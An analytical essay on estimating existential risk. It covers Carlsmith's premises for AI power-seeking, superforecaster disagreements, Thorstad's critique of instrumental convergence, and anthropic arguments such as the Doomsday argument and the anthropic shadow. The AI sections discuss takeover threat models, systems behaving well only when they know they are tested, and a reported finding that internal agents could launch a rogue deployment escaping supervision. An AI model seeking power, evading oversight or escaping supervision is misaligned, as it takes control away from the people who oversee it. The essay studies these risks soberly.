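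Bates cared more about the spread of his results than about the 1.6%. In about half of the simulated worlds the risk was below 3%, and he argued that we should find out whether we live in one of them. A spread can matter for that purpose. Suppose there is an 18% chance that a bad electrician wired a house. If so, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and otherwise it has a 1% chance, so the overall risk is about 10%. An insurer who has to set this year's premium without an inspection needs only the overall risk. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because she would sell or rewire the house if the electrician was bad and do nothing otherwise.

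The survey asked for one number per stage. Someone who answers 50% may believe that making AI safe is either easy or hopeless, and that research could reveal which. Someone else may give the same answer because they think the outcome is a toss-up however much anyone learns. The simulation treats these two people identically, so we can't use it to estimate how likely we are to be in a low-risk world.

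## What did splitting it into premises show about the argument that AI will seize power?

Bates took his six stages from Carlsmith, and other people have also assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. Comparing their estimates shows which premises they disagree about.

### The six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough for them to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a credence on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected credences in the same premises from superforecasters. The table gives their medians.

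| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that never seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
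| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Total the forecasters stated | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith thought the incentives to build AI that plans might be weak if collections of narrow tools that don't plan could do most of the work. The premise about alignment difficulty compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build dangerous ones that pass for safe. He was unsure about it because both may be hard, since ordinary testing would expose many dangerous systems. He expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar failure. He also pointed out that $1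 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage on that scale is far short of the end of human control.

He had little confidence in the total. When he tried low and high values for every premise, it ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already took the danger seriously. When he raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he gave no new credences for the individual premises, so readers could not tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

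To see whether the number of premises affected the answer, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The shorter version should have come out slightly higher than the longer one, because it drops the premise about incentives and so covers more cases, but the difference is too small to matter. However, he had tried to make the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if someone else had assigned the probabilities in the second.

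### Where the superforecasters disagreed

The superforecasters' total was lower than Carlsmith's, 1% against 5%, even though they were more pessimistic about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Their medians for these three premises multiply to 42%, and his credences to 21%. They were less worried about high-impact failures, which roughly canceled out that difference. Multiplying the first four rows of the table gives 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters, so they nearly agreed about the chance that AI systems will seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage.

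Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed about what would follow such a disaster. Carlsmith's estimates give a 38% chance that it would become an existential catastrophe (0.4 × 0.95), but the superforecasters' medians give only 2% (0.05 × 0.4). Most of that gap comes from the disempowerment premise. If the superforecasters had given the catastrophe premise Carlsmith's 95%, the product of all their medians would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

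The catastrophe premise has a different problem, which is that forecasters were sharply divided on it. In September 2022, before discussing the questions as a team, nine of 21 superforecasters put it at 95% or more and eight put it at 20% or less, so few answers were near the median of 40%. Whether a permanent loss of human power would be so bad is partly a moral question, and being good at predicting elections doesn't qualify someone to answer it. Some of the low figures may also come from people who gave the chance that such a catastrophe will happen, when the question was whether disempowerment would amount to one.

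### Totals that do not match their premises

The superforecasters' stated total of 1% is five times the product of their medians, but this doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the median of many people's products can differ from the product of their medians. In September 2022 the median total, 0.3%, was instead lower than the product of the medians, 0.9%. Finding real inconsistencies requires checking each person's total against that person's own probabilities for the premises.

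Good Judgment's public spreadsheet makes this possible. Eighteen of the 21 people gave a single number as their total, and in 15 cases it was within about a factor of two of the product. Expert 10's total was about 20 times the product, but that row averages two separate forecasts, which can cause a mismatch by itself. The other two are harder to explain. Here they are with two consistent forecasters for comparison:

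| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 9 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Expert 4 | 67.5% | 72% | 70% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| Expert 7 | 80% | 95% | 80% | 20% | 33% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 99% | 16% | 12% |

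Expert 9's answers are clearly inconsistent even without multiplying them, because the chance that all six premises are true can't be 15% if one of them has a chance of only 10%. Expert 4's inconsistency shows up only when the answers are multiplied. The total of 5% is no higher than any of the six answers, but since one premise was given 5%, the other five would have to be certain, and Expert 4 gave one of those 7%.

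Perhaps these two were answering a wider question. The spreadsheet labels the total only "existential catastrophe", so they may have included disasters that don't depend on the six premises, such as people using AI to kill one another. If so, almost all the risk they estimated lay outside Carlsmith's argument. Expert 9 would have to put the chance of catastrophe by other routes at 14.6%, while Carlsmith added only a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that his premises missed. The group's answers to another question suggest that widening the question has a smaller effect. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it exists by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Together these imply 2.4%, which is higher than their 1% but far less than 37 times as high.

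Another possible explanation is that the two forecasters misread the question about disempowerment. They may have given their overall estimate of the danger, with their earlier doubts already taken into account, instead of the conditional probability it asked for. Each forecaster's stated total is the same as their answer to that question, 15% for one and 5% for the other, though with such round numbers the match could be a coincidence. A third forecaster gave the total as "20% or around 0%", so the question evidently confused at least one person.

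Replacing the two totals with the products would lower the median of the 18 only slightly, from 0.25% to 0.2%, but would lower the average from 2.6% to 1.5%. The average therefore depends heavily on two people who each gave inconsistent answers.

### Attempts to settle it by debate

Once people know which premise they disagree about, they might debate it and move closer to agreement. Two large experiments tested whether debate brings people's views closer together, though neither was organized around Carlsmith's list.

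In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease made forecasts from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist ended up putting the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

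Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said he had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by then, and another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. About half of the specialists dropped out. Another commenter worried about the estimates themselves because, in a related survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute was surprised by the size of this effect but expected it to be smaller among people used to working with probabilities.

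A second experiment, in April and May 2023, addressed most of the complaints about shallow engagement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of the participants who changed their estimates said the debate was not the reason.

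The two groups' disagreement resembled the one in the spreadsheet. Both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. One commenter asked whether the worried group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on this one, in which case they need a reason for the exception.

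The institute also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

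Probability theory helps explain why the figure is so low. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.12% and thinks there is a 20% chance that METR will report such abilities. The report can't raise her estimate above 0.6%, because 20% of 0.6% is already her entire 0.12%. If she expected the report to raise her estimate to 10%, her estimate today would have to be at least 2%. Only evidence she considers very unlikely can raise her estimate many times over.

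### How the early forecasts have scored

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of the 38 were about AI, and both groups had underestimated its progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On average, specialists had given the results that AI achieved a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters 9.7%. Their worst forecasts were for a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

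The four AI questions are weak evidence that the specialists are also right about extinction. The specialists were too optimistic about green technology, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. People with better short-range scores did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The four AI questions were also closely related, so one mistaken belief about how fast AI was improving could explain all four misses.

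More importantly, these misses were about what AI can do, which bears mainly on the timelines premise. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument already gave that premise a higher probability than he did. If their 80% was still too low, raising it even to 100% would increase the product of their probabilities only from 0.21% to 0.26%. No question scored so far was about whether people would regain control after a large failure.

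### An audit of the claim about power

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the support for the claim that AI systems will want power, which multiplying the premises' probabilities does not test. Carlsmith's case for that claim relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal.

Thorstad found three claims under the name "instrumental convergence". The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them. A stronger one is that many kinds of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they would be likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He thinks the argument needs the strongest claim, but that its defenders mostly support the weakest, which doesn't imply the others. For example, money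 would help Thorstad to achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

One defense of the strongest claim relies on the fact that training can give AI systems goals their makers didn't intend. In one experiment, a system trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen, but points out that a misaligned system can be harmless, for example if it only slightly overvalues green tea. He expects serious mistakes to become rarer as training covers more situations. He also argues that language models already understand a great deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

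Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems in 2021 that provide a more formal defense. In a simplified case, an AI system can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. Suppose it values the three states at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four. If staying on left 99 states open, it would be best in 99% of the orders. In this sense, keeping options open is best under "most" sets of values.

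Thorstad first objects that staying on is not the same as disempowering humanity, since a system that wants to save the whales also has a reason to stay on. He then offers what is in effect a parallel case, replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 200 states and the other choice has 99, Dreamland is best in about two-thirds of the orders. Either counting orders predicts what AI systems will do, in which case engineers can make them safe by adding a Dreamland, or it doesn't, and the theorems give little reason to expect that AI will resist being shut down.

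This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts, because training doesn't assign values at random. As Thorstad says, it isn't luck that he wants to help an old lady cross the street, even though there are many ways to harm her and few ways to help.

### Replies to the audit

Thorstad's objection to the informal defense is weaker, because a system can know what is right without acting on it. Carlsmith had already observed that a program designed to lose at chess won't start trying to win when it becomes more intelligent, even if it learns what people mean by "good". Harms made a related point about tests, though he was replying to Bentham's Bulldog and not to Thorstad. Systems get harder to fool as they get smarter, and when a system knows it is being tested, its good behavior shows little more than a statement that it would never kill anyone.

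Harms also gave a reason to expect training itself to produce a desire for power. In most training tasks, a system that runs out of time or computing power is more likely to fail, so training rewards systems that hold on to these resources. Harms argued that if good behavior learned in many situations carries over to new ones, as optimists hope, a desire for resources and safety should carry over as well. This argument doesn't count possible goals, so Dreamland doesn't answer it. But people also learn early in life that money is useful, and few of them rob banks, so the argument still falls short of Thorstad's strongest claim.

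The best reply to Thorstad is that Carlsmith doesn't need the strongest claim. His premise about failures requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and his premise about disempowerment concerns their combined effect. Many systems that each seek a moderate amount of power might together leave humanity with none. Carlsmith didn't say that any of this was established, but an argument can make a claim probable enough to worry about without establishing it. Given the first three premises, he put the chance of disempowerment at 26% (0.65 × 0.4).

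Thorstad could answer that a probability needs support too, and that the defenses he examined don't show why the figure should be 26% rather than 1%. The superforecasters' medians for the same two premises multiply to 1.25%. The superforecasters may have had different reasons from his, such as confidence that people would stop a dangerous system in time. But his audit and their estimates both cast doubt on the step from AI systems seeking some power to humanity losing all of its power.

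### Evidence that Bentham's Bulldog counted twice

The same kind of audit can be used on an optimist's argument. Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, and was most specific about the evidence for two of the stages behind the 2.6%. In those stages, Bentham's Bulldog gave ordinary training and more sophisticated methods each a 70% chance of making AI systems safe.

Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism about the sophisticated methods included shaping a system's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding behavior that trainers like) and training it in many different environments. But ordinary training includes both, and that stage applies only if ordinary training has already failed. Harms asked why the two stages were separate. Merging them would give a single stage with a 91% chance of success, which might have looked less modest than two stages at 70% each.

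A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the version of Harms's essay on the forum LessWrong, defended Bentham's Bulldog by saying he had used "RLHF", the name of one training technique based on human feedback, as shorthand for current methods in general. Harms conceded that much of what he had written about that technique might therefore not apply to Bentham's Bulldog's argument. But this reading makes the double counting worse. If the first of the two stages already covers everything that resembles current methods, current methods can't also be a reason for optimism about the second.

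How much this matters depends on what evidence is left. Without new evidence for the sophisticated methods, that stage would drop out, and the estimate would be 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 8.6%. But Bentham's Bulldog did have one substantial new reason, that AI systems may do much of the safety research themselves. If that reason has some force but doesn't justify the full 70%, his other figures imply a risk between 2.6% and 8.6%.

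Harms also found a gap in the stages. Bentham's Bulldog accepted a paraphrase in which ordinary training succeeds if the large majority of powerful AI systems end up safe. Harms objected that a single unsafe system might be enough to endanger humanity, for example by holding it hostage with a weapon that could kill all life. Whether humanity is safe when most systems are safe depends on whether the safe systems could stop the others, and none of the five stages includes a probability for that.

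### What has happened since

By 2026, events had removed most of the doubt about timelines and incentives. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents used inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. So companies already build and use systems that plan, and at least some of them seem to understand what they could gain by escaping supervision.

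*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when the institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters' average answer had risen about twice as much in nine months as the specialists' had. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the specialists do.

METR's finding also bears on alignment difficulty, because developers chose to use these systems and the systems may have had a motive to act against them. The finding is close to the crux that the skeptics and the worried group identified in 2023, though a small rogue deployment is much less than the ability to survive and spread despite determined efforts to stop it. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment was that 50 years is a long time to make progress, and that reason is weaker if the systems arrive decades before 2070.

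There is less evidence about the later premises, and it is mixed. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median specialist gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Most of the events they had in mind were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, which needn't involve an AI system seeking power, and Carlsmith's threshold is ten times as high. An accident on that scale would be evidence that AI is hard to control, but it could also provoke a response that prevents a worse accident. Governments have begun to act. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but only after the models had been released.

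If timelines and incentives were certain and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's original credences would give a risk of 9.9%, and the superforecasters' medians would give 0.3%. The ratio between the two would be larger than before, because Carlsmith doubted those two premises more than the superforecasters did.

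## What has exposed errors in anthropic arguments?

The argument about AI has six premises, and events have begun to provide evidence about some of them. The Doomsday argument reaches an equally alarming conclusion from little more than a person's place in the order of human births and a rule for reasoning from it. It is the best-known example of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that you exist as an observer or from your position among other observers. Critics of the argument almost always accept its arithmetic and dispute the rule.

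### Observation selection effects

People could not survive at 10,000 degrees, so they should not be surprised to live somewhere cooler. This is a simple observation selection effect, and anthropic reasoning is mainly meant to correct for such effects. Harder cases require some care in deciding what to correct.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), describes Sarah, who fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, which tells her little about the number of smaller fish, because they would have slipped through. But suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the big holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't make her evidence worthless. She has to consider what all her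 evidence supports, including what she knows about the net.

### The Doomsday argument in numbers

The Doomsday argument relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were a random draw from the actual observers in a set called your reference class. In this argument, the reference class contains every human who will ever live.

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom simplifies the future to two possibilities. Either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Suppose you give each a probability of 0.5. About 60 billion people had been born by the start of this century, so your birth rank, or place in the order of births, is roughly 60 billion. If the total is 200 billion, a random draw has a 1 in 200 billion chance of picking the person with your exact rank. If the total is 200 trillion, the chance is 1 in 200 trillion. Your rank is therefore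 1,000 times more likely on the smaller total, and the even odds become 1,000 to 1:

P(200 billion | your rank) = 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 99.9%.

The final probability depends on the starting one. Someone who first gives the smaller total a 5% probability, as in Bostrom's example, ends at about 98%, while someone who starts at 0.1% ends at about 50%.

Bostrom compares the Doomsday argument to drawing a ball from an urn. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. They should be 99.999% sure that they picked the urn with ten balls. If a person's birth rank is like the number on a ball, the Doomsday argument works in the same way.

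### The rule that cancels the shift

Many people escape the conclusion by adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. If you start with even odds between totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, SIA shifts them to 1,000 to 1 in favor of the larger total, because it includes 1,000 times as many people you might have been. Taking your birth rank into account then shifts the odds by the same factor the other way, which makes them even again. The two shifts cancel for any pair of totals, because SIA multiplies the probability of each total by its number of people and the birth rank divides by the same number.

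Bostrom objects to SIA with a story about a presumptuous philosopher, which Burock (2025) retells briefly in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*. Scientists are debating two theories that fit all the evidence equally well. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion. A philosopher tells them they can stop because the second theory is a trillion times more likely. If an experiment then favored the first theory by a million to one, she would still prefer the second by a million to one. Most people think she can't know that much about cosmology merely because she exists.

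Radford Neal tried to do without both assumptions. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006), he used as evidence the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. But Brewer and colleagues found that this method can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. They imagined a woman who has spent her life in a cell. She starts by giving equal credence to each power of ten for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Her existence alone would make her 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand.

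### A toy model with a fair coin

A toy model is a simplified case in which everyone knows the chances. In one that Burock discusses, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person, who wears a red jacket. If it lands tails, he creates one person in a red jacket and a million in blue. You wake up in the dark, knowing all this, and estimate how likely heads is. Then the lights come on, you see that your jacket is red, and you estimate it again.

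Under SSA, the probability of heads is 50% in the dark. A red jacket is certain after heads, but only one person in 1,000,001 has one after tails, so seeing a red jacket raises the probability of heads to 99.9999%. Under SIA, the probability of heads is only about one in a million in the dark, and seeing a red jacket raises it to 50%.

The second half of this story has the same structure as the Doomsday argument, with a red jacket in place of an early birth. Two people might disagree about the original argument because one worries more about nuclear war. In the toy model they agree about every physical fact, including the fairness of the coin, and their answers still differ enormously, so the disagreement must come from the rules they use. The model can't settle which rule is right, because a person who exists only because of the toss can know the coin is fair without knowing how to count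 herself.

### Parallel cases

A parallel case exposed a clear error in another version of the argument. The astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He assumed that he had arrived at a random moment in its life, which gives a 95% chance that its remaining life would be between 1/39 and 39 times its age. It fell 20 years later, well within that range. The same formula, applied to the 60 billion humans born so far, predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more.

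*The Doomsday Argument* tests Gott's method on a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and has the explosives in the truck. Gott took Stonehenge to be about 3,868 years old, so his formula would make her 97.5% sure that it will stand for at least another 99 years, even though she has good reason to expect its destruction tonight. Gott had left out what else a person knows about the thing in question. Leslie's version avoids this mistake because it starts from probabilities based on other evidence and then adjusts them.

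Leslie's best-known analogy supports only part of his Doomsday argument. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 receive one in a later century. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. It seems sensible to put the chance of the later one at 5,000/5,003, or about 99.9%. If so, you can treat yourself as a random draw from people who live centuries apart, which the Doomsday argument also requires. But both groups of people exist in the analogy, so SSA and SIA give the same answer. In the Doomsday argument, only one of the two possible population totals is real, and the two rules give different answers.

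Burock makes a similar distinction with wolves. If a forest contains a pack of five and a pack of ten, a wolf spotted at random probably belongs to the larger pack. But suppose there is only one pack, equally likely to have five wolves or ten, and you were certain to be shown a wolf. Seeing one is then no evidence of the pack's size. Burock thinks the presumptuous philosopher treats the second situation like the first. A defender of SIA can answer that you were certain to see a wolf in the second situation, but you were never certain to exist.

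Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* contains the best-known parallel cases against SSA. In one, Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If Eve conceives, they will be the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable for a random draw, whereas if she doesn't, they will be the only two humans ever to live. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, a 50% risk of pregnancy falls to less than one in a billion.

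In another case, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve resolve to have a child, by a foolproof method, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of such a deer is ordinarily one in 10,000. If having the child would lead to two billion more humans, the odds under SSA are about 100,000 to 1 that the deer will appear.

Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't imply that Adam has magical powers over deer, although it seems to. A falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. In the same way, Adam's resolution would only be a sign that a deer was coming. An observer outside the reference class would still put the chance of a deer appearing at one in 10,000. If Adam had tried the plan, he would almost certainly have seen no deer, even though on this analysis it would have been rational for him to expect one.

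Leslie rejected the serpent's advice without giving up SSA. He held that the rule works smoothly only if the future is already as good as determined, so it doesn't apply while Eve's pregnancy is still a matter of chance. Bostrom replied that the advice sounds just as foolish if Eve knows her world is deterministic.

A defender of SSA has a better reply, which Brewer and colleagues make about people born in very small countries. Someone from Monaco who knew nothing else about the world's population could reasonably conclude that Monaco probably has more people than the United States. She would be wrong, but any good method of inference misleads a few people with unusual evidence. If Adam and Eve had billions of descendants, they would be those few, and most of their descendants could use the same rule without being misled.

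A parallel case tests an argument best when people know the right answer. They know that a truck full of explosives threatens Stonehenge, but they only have a strong feeling that Eve should worry about pregnancy. Bostrom found the remaining consequences of SSA repugnant enough to look for another theory, but admitted he had no further argument against someone willing to accept them.

### Changing the reference class

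Bostrom's solution was to allow narrower reference classes. If Eve treats herself as a draw only from humans who live as early as she does, her early birth is no surprise whether or not she has children, and the risk of pregnancy returns to 50%. The Doomsday argument fails in the same way if you treat yourself as a draw from the people born so far, because your birth rank is then equally likely under both totals. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, quotes Bostrom's view that successful uses of anthropic reasoning are "scientifically respectable" because they don't depend much on the choice of class. He rejected the Doomsday argument because it does depend on that choice.

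Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. In their main example, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the size of any country. She starts by treating every split of the combined population of Wales and the United States as equally likely. Being Welsh is evidence for a larger Welsh share, so it raises her probability that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4.

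Suppose a woman born in Wales treats herself as a random draw from the United Kingdom and North America, rather than from the United Kingdom alone. The formula then contains different populations, but Brewer and colleagues think that her conclusions about the original quantities still hold. The Welsh share of the larger group is the UK's share of that group multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK, and her birth in Wales favors higher values for both. The larger class therefore lets her draw conclusions about more quantities. Similarly, someone can run one Doomsday argument for *Homo sapiens* and another for the whole genus *Homo*, and each makes larger total populations less likely.

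Their claim holds only if your beliefs about the human share of all observers are independent of your beliefs about the number of humans. Suppose the human total is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, as before, and you are certain that 200 trillion non-human observers exist whatever happens to humanity. A larger number of humans then means a larger human share, and the two reference classes give different answers. If you treat yourself as a draw from humans alone, your rank favors the smaller human total by 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If you treat yourself as a draw from all observers, there are 200.2 trillion of them on one hypothesis and 400 trillion on the other, so the odds are only about 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Brewer and colleagues themselves say that links of this kind between beliefs are the norm in such problems.

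Their condition that the class be large enough also does not answer Bostrom's objection. They say that too small a class gives incorrect results, because a class containing only Alice would make their method the same as Neal's. But anyone who follows Bostrom chooses a small class on purpose, and would want a reason to prefer the Doomsday conclusion to the one they call incorrect. For now, they defend the larger class with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory to later work.

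### Bets

Leslie also defended his answer about the emeralds with a bet. If everyone who got an emerald bet on the earlier century, 5,000 people would lose and three would win. Bets are an attractive test because counting winners is easier than arguing about belief, but somebody has to decide whose winnings count.

Suppose God repeats the coin toss many times, and everyone bets in the dark. Nearly everyone who ever exists is created after tails, so people who bet on tails nearly always win. If the aim is to maximize total winnings, tails is the better bet, as SIA implies. If the aim is to maximize the average winnings per person for each toss, a toss that creates a million people counts no more than a toss that creates one, so heads and tails are equally good, as SSA implies. The two aims also favor different bets if only people in red jackets bet. One such person exists after every toss,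 so heads and tails are equally good for total winnings. Heads is much better for average winnings, because the bettor's loss after tails is averaged over more than a million people.

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that bets of this kind show only what the bettors care about. In one of her cases, five identical copies of a woman lie in comas for a year. Experimenters assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to her number. On waking, before she can learn her weight, each copy bets on what her number is. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of the five will win. If they instead care about each copy in proportion to her weight, they should all bet on 10. Neither aim is irrational, so the bet can't establish which number a copy should expect to have.

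A bet can expose a mistake when a physical process determines what happens to someone and an outsider can follow the outcome. *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random and plays two rounds. If she plans to keep the same gun, she has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds. If she plans to swap guns after the first, her chance is one in 1,000, so a spectator should bet on a player who keeps her gun. Some people think a player who survives the first round has learned nothing about which gun she has, because she could never have observed her own death. If they were right, she should be happy to swap. A commenter who had objected to the essay's reasoning later withdrew the objection.

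### The anthropic shadow

The mistake in the roulette game resembles one that Thomas found in published work on catastrophes. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that the geological record makes potentially fatal events look rarer than they are, because nobody survives to study the worst histories. They called these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow. Thomas quotes them as saying that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe us out.

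In one example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. A period then has a 50% chance of passing without an eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive, and a 45% chance of ending humanity. Of the periods that people live through, only 5 in 55, or one in 11, contain an eruption. So the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency survivors should expect to find in the record.

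This calculation is correct. Thomas rejects the next step, in which survivors who find an eruption in one period out of 11 conclude that the true chance is probably 5.5 times higher. A high chance would explain why survivors see so few eruptions, but it would also make survival very unlikely.

Suppose people have lived through 22 periods and find evidence of two eruptions. The table compares a true chance of 1/2 with a true chance of 1/11.

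| | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives 22 periods | 0.000002 | 0.15 |
| Survivors find exactly two eruptions | 0.28 | 0.019 |
| Both | 0.0000006 | 0.003 |

Survival favors the lower chance by about 79,000 to 1, and the second row favors the higher chance by about 15 to 1. Together they favor the lower chance by about 5,000 to 1, so the simple estimate, two eruptions in 22 periods, was right. Someone who looks only at the second row will think that the record favors the higher chance. Thomas calls this mistake a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake if she relies on a negative test without asking how likely the patient was to have the disease before the test.

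Thomas reached this conclusion through a series of parallel cases, each differing from the last in one respect. In one, Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. His dog has a known chance of barking whenever it sees heads, but it never barks. Jacob can ignore the dog, because once he has counted the heads, its silence is equally likely whatever the coin's bias. An eruption corresponds to the coin landing heads, and people surviving it corresponds to the dog staying silent.

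Next, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth's eruptions. She would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so her evidence has no selection effect, and she can use the eruption record as Jacob uses his coin tosses. Jack lives on Earth and could not have seen a fatal eruption, but he and Jill know the same facts about the Earth's past. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

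The correction affects other published estimates too. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how often the Earth might be destroyed by an event such as vacuum decay, which would destroy every planet in its path. They used a complicated method to avoid relying on the Earth's survival, and concluded with 95% confidence that the typical time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that counting survival as evidence in their model raises this minimum to about 4.5 billion years.

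Thomas's case depends on several assumptions. His toy model has a constant chance of eruption, a known chance of surviving each one, and a record long enough to outweigh people's prior beliefs. More controversially, he assumes that Jill should match her credences to the known chances even though eruptions affect how many people exist. A supporter of SSA who uses a broad reference class may disagree, because she takes the Doomsday argument as a separate reason to expect fewer people. Thomas also assumes that someone who knew only that he was either Jack or Jill should consider the two equally likely.

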